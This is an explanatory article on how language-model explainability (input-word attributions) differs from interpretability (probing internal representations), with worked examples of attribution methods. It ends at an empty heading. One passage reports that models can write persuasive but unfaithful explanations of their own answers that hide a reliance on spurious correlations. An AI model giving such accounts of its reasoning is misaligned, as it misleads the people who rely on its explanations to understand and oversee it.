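# Interpretability and explainability in language models: which features drive predictions and what linguistic information is encoded

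## The two questions asked about a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", it computes the probability of each possible next word, and a good model of English gives "are" a much higher probability than "is". People who want to understand such a model ask two questions. The first is which input words make "are" more probable than "is". The second is whether the numbers inside the model encode the fact that the subject is plural. Researchers use the terms "explainability" and "interpretability" for these questions, but not consistently, and people can easily mistake evidence about one question for evidence about the other.

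### From text to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the general design. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes a small example, Pythia-70m, which belongs to a family of open models built for research.

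The model first splits the text into tokens. A common word is a single token, while a rare word is split into fragments. Pythia-70m has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. The splits don't follow grammar. "Go" and "goes" are separate tokens, numbers 564 and 4566, while "upholds" is split into "up" and "holds". For common words, the model therefore never receives the ending "-s" as a separate token, and it has to learn from usage that "keys" is the plural of "key". "The keys to the cabinet" is five tokens, one per word.

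In Pythia-70m, a lookup table turns each token into a vector of 512 numbers, which then passes through six layers. Each layer computes further vectors and adds them to the token's vector, so every token has a representation at every layer. Part of each layer works on one token at a time. The other part, attention, is the only one that moves information between tokens.

Attention matters here because the model predicts the next word from the representation of the last token, and the last token is "cabinet", which is singular. The plural has to travel. An attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) computes a query vector for "cabinet", and a key vector and a value vector for each token up to and including it. (These key vectors have nothing to do with the keys in the sentence.) The head multiplies the query with each key vector to get a score, converts the scores into weights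 a₁ to a₅ that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + a₄v₄ + a₅v₅

If the weight on "keys" is large, information from "keys" ends up in the representation of "cabinet". Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* that in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, a single head carries most of the number information from the subject to the point of prediction.

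At the end the model multiplies the last token's final vector, h, with a stored vector u for every token in the vocabulary. That gives each token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The sum is the same for every token, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

log p(are) − log p(is) = h · (u_are − u_is)

Saying that a model "prefers" "are" means only that this difference is positive. In tests by Yao and colleagues, the difference averaged 3.48 in favour of the correct verb at the end of training, which makes the correct verb about 32 times as probable as the incorrect one.

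### Training, and two kinds of output

The model learns agreement in pretraining, without anyone writing in the rule. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters over a very large body of text to give the actual next token a higher probability. The Pythia models that Yao and colleagues followed always favoured singular verbs up to step 512 of 143,000, whatever the subject, and had largely learned agreement by step 2,000. BERT, an older model common in this literature, learned by filling in blanks instead. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) gives it sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies". BERT's input includes the words on both sides of the gap, so words after the verb can also affect its prediction.

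Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. It can adapt the same model to quite different uses. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) fine-tuned two copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B on the same dataset of sentence pairs. One copy became a classifier, with a small added output layer that uses the last token's vector to score a handful of labels. The other became a text generator that writes new sentence pairs to fit a given label.

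Explaining a classifier means explaining one choice among a few labels, whereas explaining a generator means explaining a choice from the whole vocabulary for every token it writes. For example, "are" competes with "were" and "in" as well as with "is". Ferrando and colleagues point out that scores for the question "why this word?" are likely to mix grammar with meaning, and that asking "why this word instead of that one?" can avoid this problem.

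### Three things called "features"

Ferrando and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition of a feature. In studies of which words influenced a prediction, a feature is a piece of the input, such as the token "keys". In other studies, it is a fact about the text that a person could label, such as that "keys" is a noun, is plural or is the subject. In studies of a model's internals, it is often a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers against which researchers can measure any representation. "Input feature", "linguistic property" and "direction" are clearer names for these three meanings.

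Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for directions with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. One direction was strong on plural nouns and weak on singular ones. When they lowered it on a plural subject, Pythia-70m shifted towards singular verbs. But several directions marked plural nouns, and one seemed to respond only to plural nouns for humans, such as "children", so a grammatical property like plural may not correspond to any single thing in the model.

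### One sentence, two questions

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The verb has to agree with "keys", but a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would write "is". Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor.

Linzen and colleagues studied LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running state. An LSTM trained specifically to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural was wrong in only 0.83% of cases from Wikipedia. Most of those cases are easy, but the error rate rose to about 6% when the last noun before the verb was an attractor. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder cases, and the researchers concluded that next-word prediction was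 not enough to learn agreement. That conclusion now looks too pessimistic. Yao and colleagues studied a billion-parameter Pythia model trained only on next-word prediction, and it got 94.8% of their constructed pairs right. A pair counted as right only if the model chose the correct verb form after both "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The model's remaining errors were in cases with attractors.

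One way to find out which words mattered is to change them and see how the output changes. If replacing "keys" with "key" changes the model's prediction from "are" to "is", then "keys" was driving the prediction. The result is usually a score for each word, called an attribution. Jumelet's lecture slides, *Evaluating and Interpreting Language Models*, give the example of "The athletes above Barbara" followed by "approve". "Athletes" scores 0.25, "Barbara" scores −0.12 because it counts against "approve", and the other two words score 0.01 each, for a total of 0.15.

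That procedure does not require examining the model's representations. The same four scores would be consistent with a model that marks every plural noun in the same way and uses that mark to predict the verb form, or with one that has only learned that "athletes" and "approve" tend to occur together. The attribution therefore identifies which words drove the prediction but not what linguistic information the model encodes.

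The other question, what information a model encodes, can be studied with a probe, a small separate model. Researchers collect the representation of "cabinet" from many such sentences, some with singular subjects and some with plural ones, and train the probe to predict the subject's number from it. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the representation contains that information. The probe's success does not identify which word the information came from. As Ferrando and colleagues stress, it also does not show that the model used the information to choose "are". Testing that takes a further experiment. Solinsky and Pakhomov, for example, found that Pythia-70m has more directions that mark plural nouns than directions that affect the verb when altered.

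Studies of subject-verb agreement have addressed both questions. *Under the Hood* (2018) trained probes on the internal states of a recurrent network to see how it tracked grammatical number. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) scored how much each input word contributed to the network's prediction in sentences like "The keys on the table are".

### Shortcuts

The gap between what a model encodes and what drives its output has practical consequences. The best-known case comes from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. "The doctor saw the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer saw the doctor", but a model that judged by shared words would label this pair as entailment because every word of the hypothesis occurs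 in the premise. Word overlap is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sound reason for it.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) showed why a model would learn the overlap rule. They searched MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, for pairs in which the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. The rule gave the right answer for 2,158 of these pairs and the wrong answer for only 261. Even those 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, and a model could handle those with a second crude rule about the word "not".

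They then built a test set, HANS, in which the rule fails on half of the pairs. Four models trained on MNLI scored well on the MNLI test set. On the HANS pairs where the rule fails, most of their accuracies were below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. BERT got 84% on MNLI and 0% on HANS pairs that swap two nouns, like the doctor and the lawyer. Expert human annotators got 97% on a sample of HANS.

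McCoy and colleagues thought that BERT could most likely tell who saw whom, but that the fine-tuning data had done little to train it to use this information. They inferred this from the same model's good performance on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects, and did not observe it directly. A second experiment supports the inference. After they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS. Some of that improvement may come from memorising the templates, since BERT did not always handle sentence types that they had left out of the added data.

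The result still holds, at least for BERT with ordinary fine-tuning. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that this model scores 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5%, with a spread of 9.8 points, on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads. Evidence on larger models is more indirect. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that large language models mostly did better at inference on original metaphor datasets than on paraphrases with less word overlap. This suggests that the models rely on overlap but does not establish it, because paraphrasing also changes other things, such as sentence length.

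Two models with the same test score may differ in whether they depend on a shortcut, which is a reason to consider more than the score when choosing between them. Combining models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and models that learned the same shortcut from the same training data tend to fail together, as all four did on HANS.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

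If a model relies on word overlap, a good explanation of its answer should reveal that. Many explanations would not, yet people may still find them convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two standards that researchers had often merged: faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what the model did, and plausibility, or how right it looks to a person.

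They imagine a system that explains each answer by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, so they make better decisions. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer. On correct answers, the explanations are plausible but entirely unfaithful, yet the system would count as a success in a study that measured only how well users performed. Asking people whether an explanation seems right is no better a test of faithfulness, because people who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

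The problem is more pressing now that models can write fluent explanations of their own answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions both the faithfulness of these self-explanations and the existing tests of it, partly because a model can give a different answer and explanation when run again on the same input.

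*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more hopeful and proposes a test that does not depend on how convincing an explanation sounds. An observer sees the model's answer, once with the explanation and once without, and predicts what the model will do on a closely related input. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate. Suppose the explanation for "are" is that "keys" is the plural subject. An observer who relies on it will expect "is" after "The key to the cabinets", which can be checked against the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no explanation to be faithful everywhere, because any explanation simplifies the model it describes. They asked for measures of whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

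## What people mean by interpretability and explainability

Researchers don't agree on how the words "interpretability" and "explainability" match the two questions about "The keys to the cabinet are". Some treat the words as synonyms, while others use one for a kind of model and the other for a kind of analysis. The US government's standards institute defines them nearly the other way round from most people in a recent set of interviews.

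### One idea or two

In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) sorted earlier work into three positions. Some authors use the words interchangeably, especially in surveys and applied papers, where "interpretability" may mean that a model is transparent or that someone can explain its individual predictions. Others treat interpretability as the more basic notion, because a model whose mechanism people can follow explains its own outputs. A third group holds the reverse, that an explainable model is automatically interpretable but an interpretable model may not give valid explanations, which often have to identify causes. Zhong did not select the works at random, so the review does not show how common each position is.

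People understandably merge the terms "interpretability" and "explainability". Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a definition by Doshi-Velez and Kim, who call a system interpretable if it has the ability "to explain or to present" its output in terms a person can understand. If being interpretable just means being able to explain, the two terms mean nearly the same thing.

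### Readable models and added explanations

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes a traditional usage in which a model is interpretable if a person can understand how it works without further processing, as with a small decision tree. In this usage, explainability refers to secondary methods for finding out why a model produced an output when the model is too complex to understand directly. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast between interpretability as a passive property of a model and explainability as an active process of producing reasons that people can understand.

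Suppose a program scores film reviews by adding 2 points for every "wonderful" and subtracting 3 for every "dull". A reader can calculate any review's score by hand and know in advance which words won't affect it. Pythia-70m's outputs can't be worked out this way by looking at its 512-number vectors, so we need a separate method to explain them.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin holds a strict version of this view. In the definitions that Broniatowski quotes, she calls a model interpretable if its designers have constrained its form so that it is "useful to someone" or obeys "structural knowledge of the domain". For example, a credit model could be constrained so that a higher income never lowers the score. Rudin calls an opaque model explainable if somebody has built a second model to explain it. She argues for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions because the second model cannot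 match the opaque one everywhere, and its explanation is wrong wherever the two disagree. If they always agreed, people could discard the opaque model and use the second one instead.

Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) makes a related distinction between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which people extract from a model after training. Lipton counted both as "interpretability" and complained that papers often claimed interpretability without defining it.

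Rudin's usage suits a decision about which model to build. It is less helpful for studying a language model that already exists, because almost no current language model is interpretable in her sense. (Researchers have built a few that they intend to be readable, and these matter when choosing between models.)

### The whole model or one output

For language models, Atakishiyev and colleagues distinguish the two terms differently, using "mechanistic interpretability" for the study of a model's inner workings and "local explainability" for the study of why it made a particular prediction.

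Researchers who call their work mechanistic interpretability usually mean that they try to reverse-engineer a trained network by finding out which parts compute what and how the parts combine. A typical result is Yao and colleagues' finding that a single attention head carries most of the number information to the point of prediction. This usage is nearly the opposite of Rudin's, since she would call these networks uninterpretable.

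Saphra and Wiegreffe found in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that some specialists reserve "mechanistic" for claims about causes, while others apply it to any study of a model's internals. The word has also become the name of a research community. A probe counts as mechanistic only in the broad sense, because finding information in a model's internals does not show that the model uses it.

Explanations of a whole model overlap with explanations of single outputs. Researchers often discover a mechanism by asking why a model preferred "are" to "is" in particular sentences, and their description of the mechanism then also explains those outputs. They can also make a general claim about a model without looking inside it, by averaging word scores over thousands of sentences. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, instead defines interpretability as how easily a person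 can understand a model's internal workings, and explainability as the methods that describe its behaviour from the outside.

### Fifteen interviews

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people who work with these methods what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. They held the interviews between December 2023 and September 2024. Their participant list has five people from universities and ten from companies, although they report only nine from industry when discussing the study's limitations. The interviewees worked in nine countries and had at least two years' experience.

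Seven of the 15 people agreed that the terms are interchangeable. Ten tied explainability to a model's outputs, and ten tied interpretability to understanding the model itself, including its internals. At least two people must therefore have considered the terms interchangeable while still tying explainability to outputs, so for some the difference was one of emphasis. The practitioners used the terms more consistently than the university researchers. After reporting the definitions, Dhaini and colleagues used "explainability" for both.

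Eleven of the interviewees found their methods insufficient for their goals, and four found them sufficient. All 15 used SHAP or LIME, two popular methods for scoring input words, and six also used gradient-based methods. Their dissatisfaction is therefore evidence about attempts to explain outputs and not about probing, which Dhaini and colleagues do not list among the methods used. The interviewees most wanted explanations that were faithful and simple, and many struggled to judge how good theirs were.

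A sample of 15 can show that specialists disagree, but not how widespread the disagreement is. Even if the sample had been random, seven out of 15 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 73%. It was not random, because the researchers approached 94 people, some of them existing contacts, and interviewed the 14 who expressed interest plus one referral. People who accept such an invitation may care more about explanations, or be more frustrated with them, than people who ignore it. Dhaini and colleagues also warn against generalising from their percentages.

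### NIST's definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, *AI RMF 1.0*. It defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". NIST adds that explainability can show "how" a system made a decision, and interpretability can show "why".

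Most of the interviewees would presumably place the influence of "keys" on the choice of "are" under explainability, and the attention head carrying the subject's number under interpretability. Under NIST's definitions, however, the attention head belongs under explainability because it is a mechanism. The influence of "keys" fits better under interpretability, because NIST recommends addressing risks to interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction.

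The swap is not exact, and Broniatowski's paper, which NIST published and the framework cites, helps show why. Broniatowski draws on experimental psychology and treats explanation and interpretation as two ways a person can understand the same output. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic. The two differ in their level of technical detail and in whether they include what the user should do.

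If a grammar checker flags "The keys to the cabinet is", a description of its attention weights would be an explanation in Broniatowski's sense, and the message "Your verb should be plural" would be an interpretation. Broniatowski, writing for NIST, differs most clearly from the interviewees on audience. The interviewees associated explainability with the end user and interpretability with technical matters, whereas Broniatowski considers explanations better suited to technical staff and interpretations better suited to decision-makers.

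Zhong's own proposal also defines both words by what people do. An analyst interprets evidence about a system and then explains it to somebody else, who has to interpret the explanation in turn. On this account, the same study of a model can involve both interpretation and explanation.

NIST's definitions of interpretability and explainability could still change. NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), according to the web edition. The changes listed there from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 concern references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, not these two terms.

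### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision about them. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* has the text as amended to 27 July 2026. The right covers decisions that a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system) bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

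Such a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the decision's main elements. EU or national law can make exceptions, and Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Under the timetable before the July 2026 amendments, the right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*.

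Article 86 concerns individual decisions, so it is closer to the question of what drove an output than to what a model encodes. But the deployer makes the decision, and the model's output is only one factor in it. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that its model gave the application a low score, and that an officer refused the loan because of the score and a missed payment. This reply would describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision without identifying which words in the application lowered the score.

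It is debatable whether that would be enough. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, goes further and calls for explanations that cover the specific data used, how the system used them and how it reached the outcome. Such an explanation would have to include something close to an attribution, but BEUC is a campaigning group and its position is not law.

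Regulation B, an American rule on credit, requires a lender who refuses an application to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as Broniatowski quotes it. This is close to a legal demand for faithfulness. Article 86 does not spell out a standard of accuracy, although an inaccurate explanation would hardly help somebody challenge a decision.

Article 13 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. "Interpret" here is close to NIST's sense of understanding what an output means. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Zhong points out that the Act's transparency requirements vary with context and do not demand the same kind of explanation for every output. None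 of these articles requires anyone to find out which linguistic properties a model's representations encode.

### When the choice of word matters

Suppose a lender uses a language model to score written loan applications and refuses one from a woman. A researcher then trains a probe that recovers applicants' sex from the model's representations with high accuracy. This result shows that the model encodes sex, but not that sex affected her score, because a model can encode information it does not use, as McCoy and colleagues suspected of BERT. If people call the result "explaining the model", they could easily conclude from it that the model gave her a low score because she is a woman.

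The lender could just as easily make the opposite mistake, concluding that sex doesn't affect the model's scores because an attribution for her application puts no weight on any word that reveals her sex. The attribution covers only one output, and sex could still affect other applicants' scores. Even for her application, a better test would be to change only the words that reveal her sex and see whether the score changes.

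These differing definitions can also cause trouble in contracts. A buyer who asks for an "interpretable" model might get one simple enough to read if the supplier follows Rudin's definition, or an opaque one with a plain statement of what each output means for the user if the supplier follows NIST's.

Readers can often understand a paper whichever term it uses. Kancharla distinguishes interpretability from explainability, compares three ways of scoring input words under the heading of explainability, and then calls one of them an "interpretability method". Readers can still tell what the comparison involved, because Kancharla names the methods, the model and the data.

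Kancharla's use of "faithfulness" is a bigger problem, because the study's test for it measures plausibility. Kancharla judges faithfulness by whether the highlighted words plausibly influenced the prediction, and rates the method whose highlights best matched human intuition as highly faithful.

From here on, "explainability" means trying to say why a model gave a particular output, chiefly by finding which input features drove it. "Interpretability" means trying to understand the model itself, including what its internal states encode, independently of any one output. Most of the interviewees used the words this way, and Atakishiyev and colleagues use them similarly for language models.

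This usage has drawbacks. Readers who know the words from NIST's framework will often have to swap them, and what Rudin calls an interpretable model needs another name, such as a readable model. The usage is also awkward for experiments in which researchers alter an attention head and watch a single prediction change, because these explain an output through the model's internals. For such experiments, stating what the researchers changed and what they measured is more informative than choosing between the two words.

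## How importance scores for input words are defined

Researchers define the scores in an attribution in several ways, and the definitions can disagree even about whether a word raised or lowered the output. Two words are enough to see this. Suppose a sentiment model gives favourable text a positive score and unfavourable text a negative one, with these results:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
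| not | −0.2 |
| good | 0.6 |
| not good | −0.6 |

If the effects of the two words added up, "not good" would score −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4. Its actual score is −0.6. The difference of −1.0 is the interaction between the words, which belongs to neither word alone. Much of the disagreement between methods comes from how much of this interaction they assign to each word.

### Deleting one word at a time

Leave-one-out deletion compares the model's output f on the full text x with its output when one word is missing:

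score(i) = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Deleting "not" leaves "good", so "not" gets −0.6 − 0.6 = −1.2. Deleting "good" leaves "not", so "good" gets −0.6 − (−0.2) = −0.4. The two scores add up to −1.6, although "not good" scores only 0.6 below the empty text. This happens because each word's score includes the whole interaction between the two words.

The method runs the model once on the full text and once more for each word, with that word removed. A word can be removed in several ways. Deleting "keys" from "The keys to the cabinet" leaves the ungrammatical "The to the cabinet" and moves every later word forward by one place. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, keep the word's position and replace its vector with zeros. Another option is to replace the word with a placeholder such as "UNK", for "unknown". The model may have seen few inputs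 like these in training, so a large change in its output may be partly due to the unusual input. The same problem affects tests that measure faithfulness by deleting words.

### Gradients

The gradient for a word, gᵢ, is a list of slopes that give the rate at which the output changes as each number in the word's vector changes. Gradient times input multiplies these slopes with the vector itself and adds up the products:

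score(i) = gᵢ · xᵢ

This estimates how much the output would change if the word's vector shrank to zero, assuming the slopes stay constant as it shrinks. A missing word is therefore represented by a vector of zeros, as in Yin and Neubig's version of deletion. The advantage is that scoring every word takes only one forward pass and one backward pass, however long the text is, because the backward pass computes all the slopes together.

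The slopes often don't stay the same. If a word has pushed the output up to a level where it flattens out, the slope there is close to zero, and the word gets almost no credit for a large effect. Integrated gradients deals with this by choosing a baseline input x′ and averaging the slopes along the straight line from x′ to x:

score(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over m points on the line (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026, *Matryoshka Attribution*). This takes m forward and m backward passes. The user has to choose the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists common choices, including a vector of zeros, the average input, samples from the training data and, for text, a paraphrase of the sentence.

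To apply either method to "not good", we need to know what the model does between the four texts in the table. Let n and g measure how far "not" and "good" are present, from 0 to 1. The simplest function that gives all four scores is

f(n, g) = −0.2n + 0.6g − ng

With both words fully present, the slopes are −0.2 − 1 = −1.2 for "not" and 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for "good". Gradient times input therefore gives the same scores as deletion. On the line from the empty text to the full phrase, n and g both equal α, so the slopes are −0.2 − α and 0.6 − α. Averaging these slopes along the line gives the integrated gradients, −0.7 and 0.1.

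But other functions, such as the one we get by replacing ng with n²g, produce the same four scores. With that change, gradient times input gives "not" a score of −2.2 instead of −1.2, and integrated gradients gives about −0.87 and 0.27 instead of −0.7 and 0.1. Two models that agree on every text can therefore get different gradient scores, because their outputs differ at points in between that don't correspond to any text.

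### LIME's local linear model

LIME avoids gradients and needs only the model's outputs. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, describe how it works on text. LIME makes about 1,000 copies of the text. For each copy, it picks at random how many distinct words to delete and then which ones, and it removes every occurrence of a chosen word. It runs the model on all the copies and fits a linear model to the outputs:

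f(z) ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + bₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if the copy contains word i and 0 otherwise, and bᵢ is the word's score. The fit weights each copy, usually more heavily if it is closer to the original. Missing words are not replaced, and a copy that lacks one word usually lacks others, so the scores depend on how the model treats texts with many gaps.

For "not good" there are only four possible texts. If all four get equal weight, the best linear fit gives −0.7 for "not" and 0.1 for "good". If the full phrase instead gets a weight of 4, each single word 2 and the empty text 1, the scores become about −0.87 and −0.07. The score for "good" changes sign because the definition of "close" has changed, even though the model is the same.

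LIME works well on simple models. Lopardo and Garreau tested it on a classifier that calls a review positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". On a review with all three words, LIME gave the highest weight to "good", smaller, equal weights to "not" and "bad", and almost no weight to the other words. This matches the rule, since "good" is enough by itself, while "not" and "bad" are only enough together.

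### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. For a text, the players are the words and the payoff is the model's output. One starts with the empty text, adds the words one at a time, records how much each word changes the output, and averages over all possible orders. "Not good" has two orders:

| Order | Change from adding "not" | Change from adding "good" |
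|---|---|---|
| "not" first | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| "good" first | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| Average | −0.7 | 0.1 |

The Shapley values are the averages, −0.7 and 0.1. They add up to −0.6, the full difference between "not good" and the empty text, because each word takes half of the interaction. For n words the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i. |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the output when only those words are present. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the input words in which exactly the words in S come before word i. For a two-word input, this share is always 1/2.

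An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of words, which means 2ⁿ runs. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate Shapley values more cheaply. One of them, kernel SHAP, fits a linear model to the presence and absence of words, as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. For the example, with 50 steps for integrated gradients, equal weights for LIME and the simplest function for the two gradient methods, the results and costs are:

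| Method | "not" | "good" | Cost for a text of 20 different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out deletion | −1.2 | −0.4 | 21 runs |
| Gradient times input | −1.2 | −0.4 | 1 run and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | −0.7 | 0.1 | 50 runs and 50 backward passes |
| LIME | −0.7 | 0.1 | about 1,000 runs |
| Exact Shapley values | −0.7 | 0.1 | 1,048,576 runs |

The formula does not specify how to compute v(S) when some words are missing. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three common methods. The first replaces each missing feature with a fixed reference value, which is similar to leaving the word out, as in the example. The second, called marginal, fills the gaps with values from other inputs, whether or not they fit, and averages the results. In "The keys to the cabinet", it might replace "cabinet" with "quickly". The third, called conditional, averages only over values that are likely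 given the remaining words, such as "house" or "car". This avoids nonsense but requires estimating how likely each replacement is, which is difficult. The marginal and conditional methods always agree only if the features are independent, so they can give different results for the words in a sentence, which depend on one another.

### Why "good" gets two different signs

The deletion score for "good", −0.4, measures how much "good" changes the score when "not" is already there. It lowers the score from −0.2 to −0.6. The Shapley value, 0.1, measures how much "good" contributes to the gap between "not good" and the empty text, averaged over both orders of adding the words. "Good" adds 0.6 when it comes first and subtracts 0.4 when it comes second, which averages to 0.1.

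Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Deleting "good" would raise the score by 0.4, although its Shapley value of 0.1 might suggest that the score would fall. The value 0.1 does not describe any single change to the text, because adding "good" changes the score by either 0.6 or −0.4.

### Scores for a generated word

When a language model generates "are", an ordinary attribution mixes the reasons for choosing a verb with the reasons for choosing a plural one. Yin and Neubig separate these reasons with contrastive explanations, which compare the predicted token (the target) with an alternative (the foil).

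The change to the definitions is small. Instead of the score q(target) that the model gives the target, contrastive explanations use the difference q(target) − q(foil). Contrastive gradient times input takes the gradient of this difference. Contrastive deletion measures how much the difference changes when a word is missing:

score(i) = [q(target | x) − q(target | x without i)] − [q(foil | x) − q(foil | x without i)]

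A vector of zeros still replaces the missing word. The amount of computation also hardly changes for one target and one foil, because a single run of the model already scores every token.

The following scores for "The keys to the cabinet" are invented, but they show why the difference matters:

| Input | q(are) | q(is) | q(are) − q(is) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Without "keys" | 5.5 | 7.0 | −1.5 |
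| Without "cabinet" | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Plain deletion gives "keys" a score of 9.0 − 5.5 = 3.5 and "cabinet" 9.0 − 5.0 = 4.0, so by this measure "cabinet" is the main reason for "are". Its score is high because without it the text stops at "The keys to the", where a noun should come next, and both verbs become unlikely. Contrastive deletion gives "keys" 3.0 − (−1.5) = 4.5 and "cabinet" 3.0 − 4.0 = −1.0. "Keys" is therefore the reason for "are" instead of "is", and the singular "cabinet" counts slightly against "are", as expected of an attractor.

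Yin and Neubig found the same pattern in real models. When GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", plain gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word, "from". Contrastive scores identify "dog" as the reason the model predicts "barking" instead of "crying", and "stop" as the reason it predicts "barking" instead of "walking".

They also tested the methods on 12 types of sentence from BLiMP, a collection of paired sentences, one grammatical and one not. One pair contrasts "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" with "A sketch of lights don't appear". For each type, they wrote a rule to pick out the word that determines which sentence is grammatical, here "sketch". In the language models GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion), contrastive scores agreed with these rules better overall than plain scores, which did not always do better than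 random scores. The advantage was mostly larger when the determining word was further from the predicted word.

This is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness. The rules pick out the word that ought to matter, so if a model chose the right verb for a bad reason, a faithful explanation would not match the rule. Yin and Neubig's user study is closer to a test of faithfulness. Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with plain gradient times input, and 65.6% with the contrastive version. Plain and contrastive deletion gave 63.1% and 64.6%. These gains are modest, and when GPT-2's choice differed from the word in the original text, the students were right only about 52% of the time even with contrastive explanations, barely above chance.

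### Completeness and linearity

With so many definitions, researchers have looked for properties that a good one should always have, which they call axioms. Completeness requires the scores to account for the whole difference between the output and the baseline:

score(1) + … + score(n) = f(x) − f(baseline)

If the baseline is a set of inputs instead of one, f(baseline) is the average output over the set. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are complete, since −0.7 + 0.1 = −0.6 − 0. Deletion is not complete, and LIME is not always complete. With the second set of weights, LIME's scores for "not good" add up to about −0.93.

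Linearity requires that if a model f is the sum of two functions, each feature's score for f is the sum of its scores for those functions. Some models add up one function per feature, f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). For these models, the score that integrated gradients or Shapley values give a feature depends only on that feature's own function, because both methods satisfy linearity and give a score of zero to any feature that a function ignores. By completeness, the score of feature i is then fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(baselineᵢ).

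For this kind of model, a feature's score depends only on the function's values at the input and the baseline, so it contains no information about how the function behaves near the input.

### The impossibility theorem

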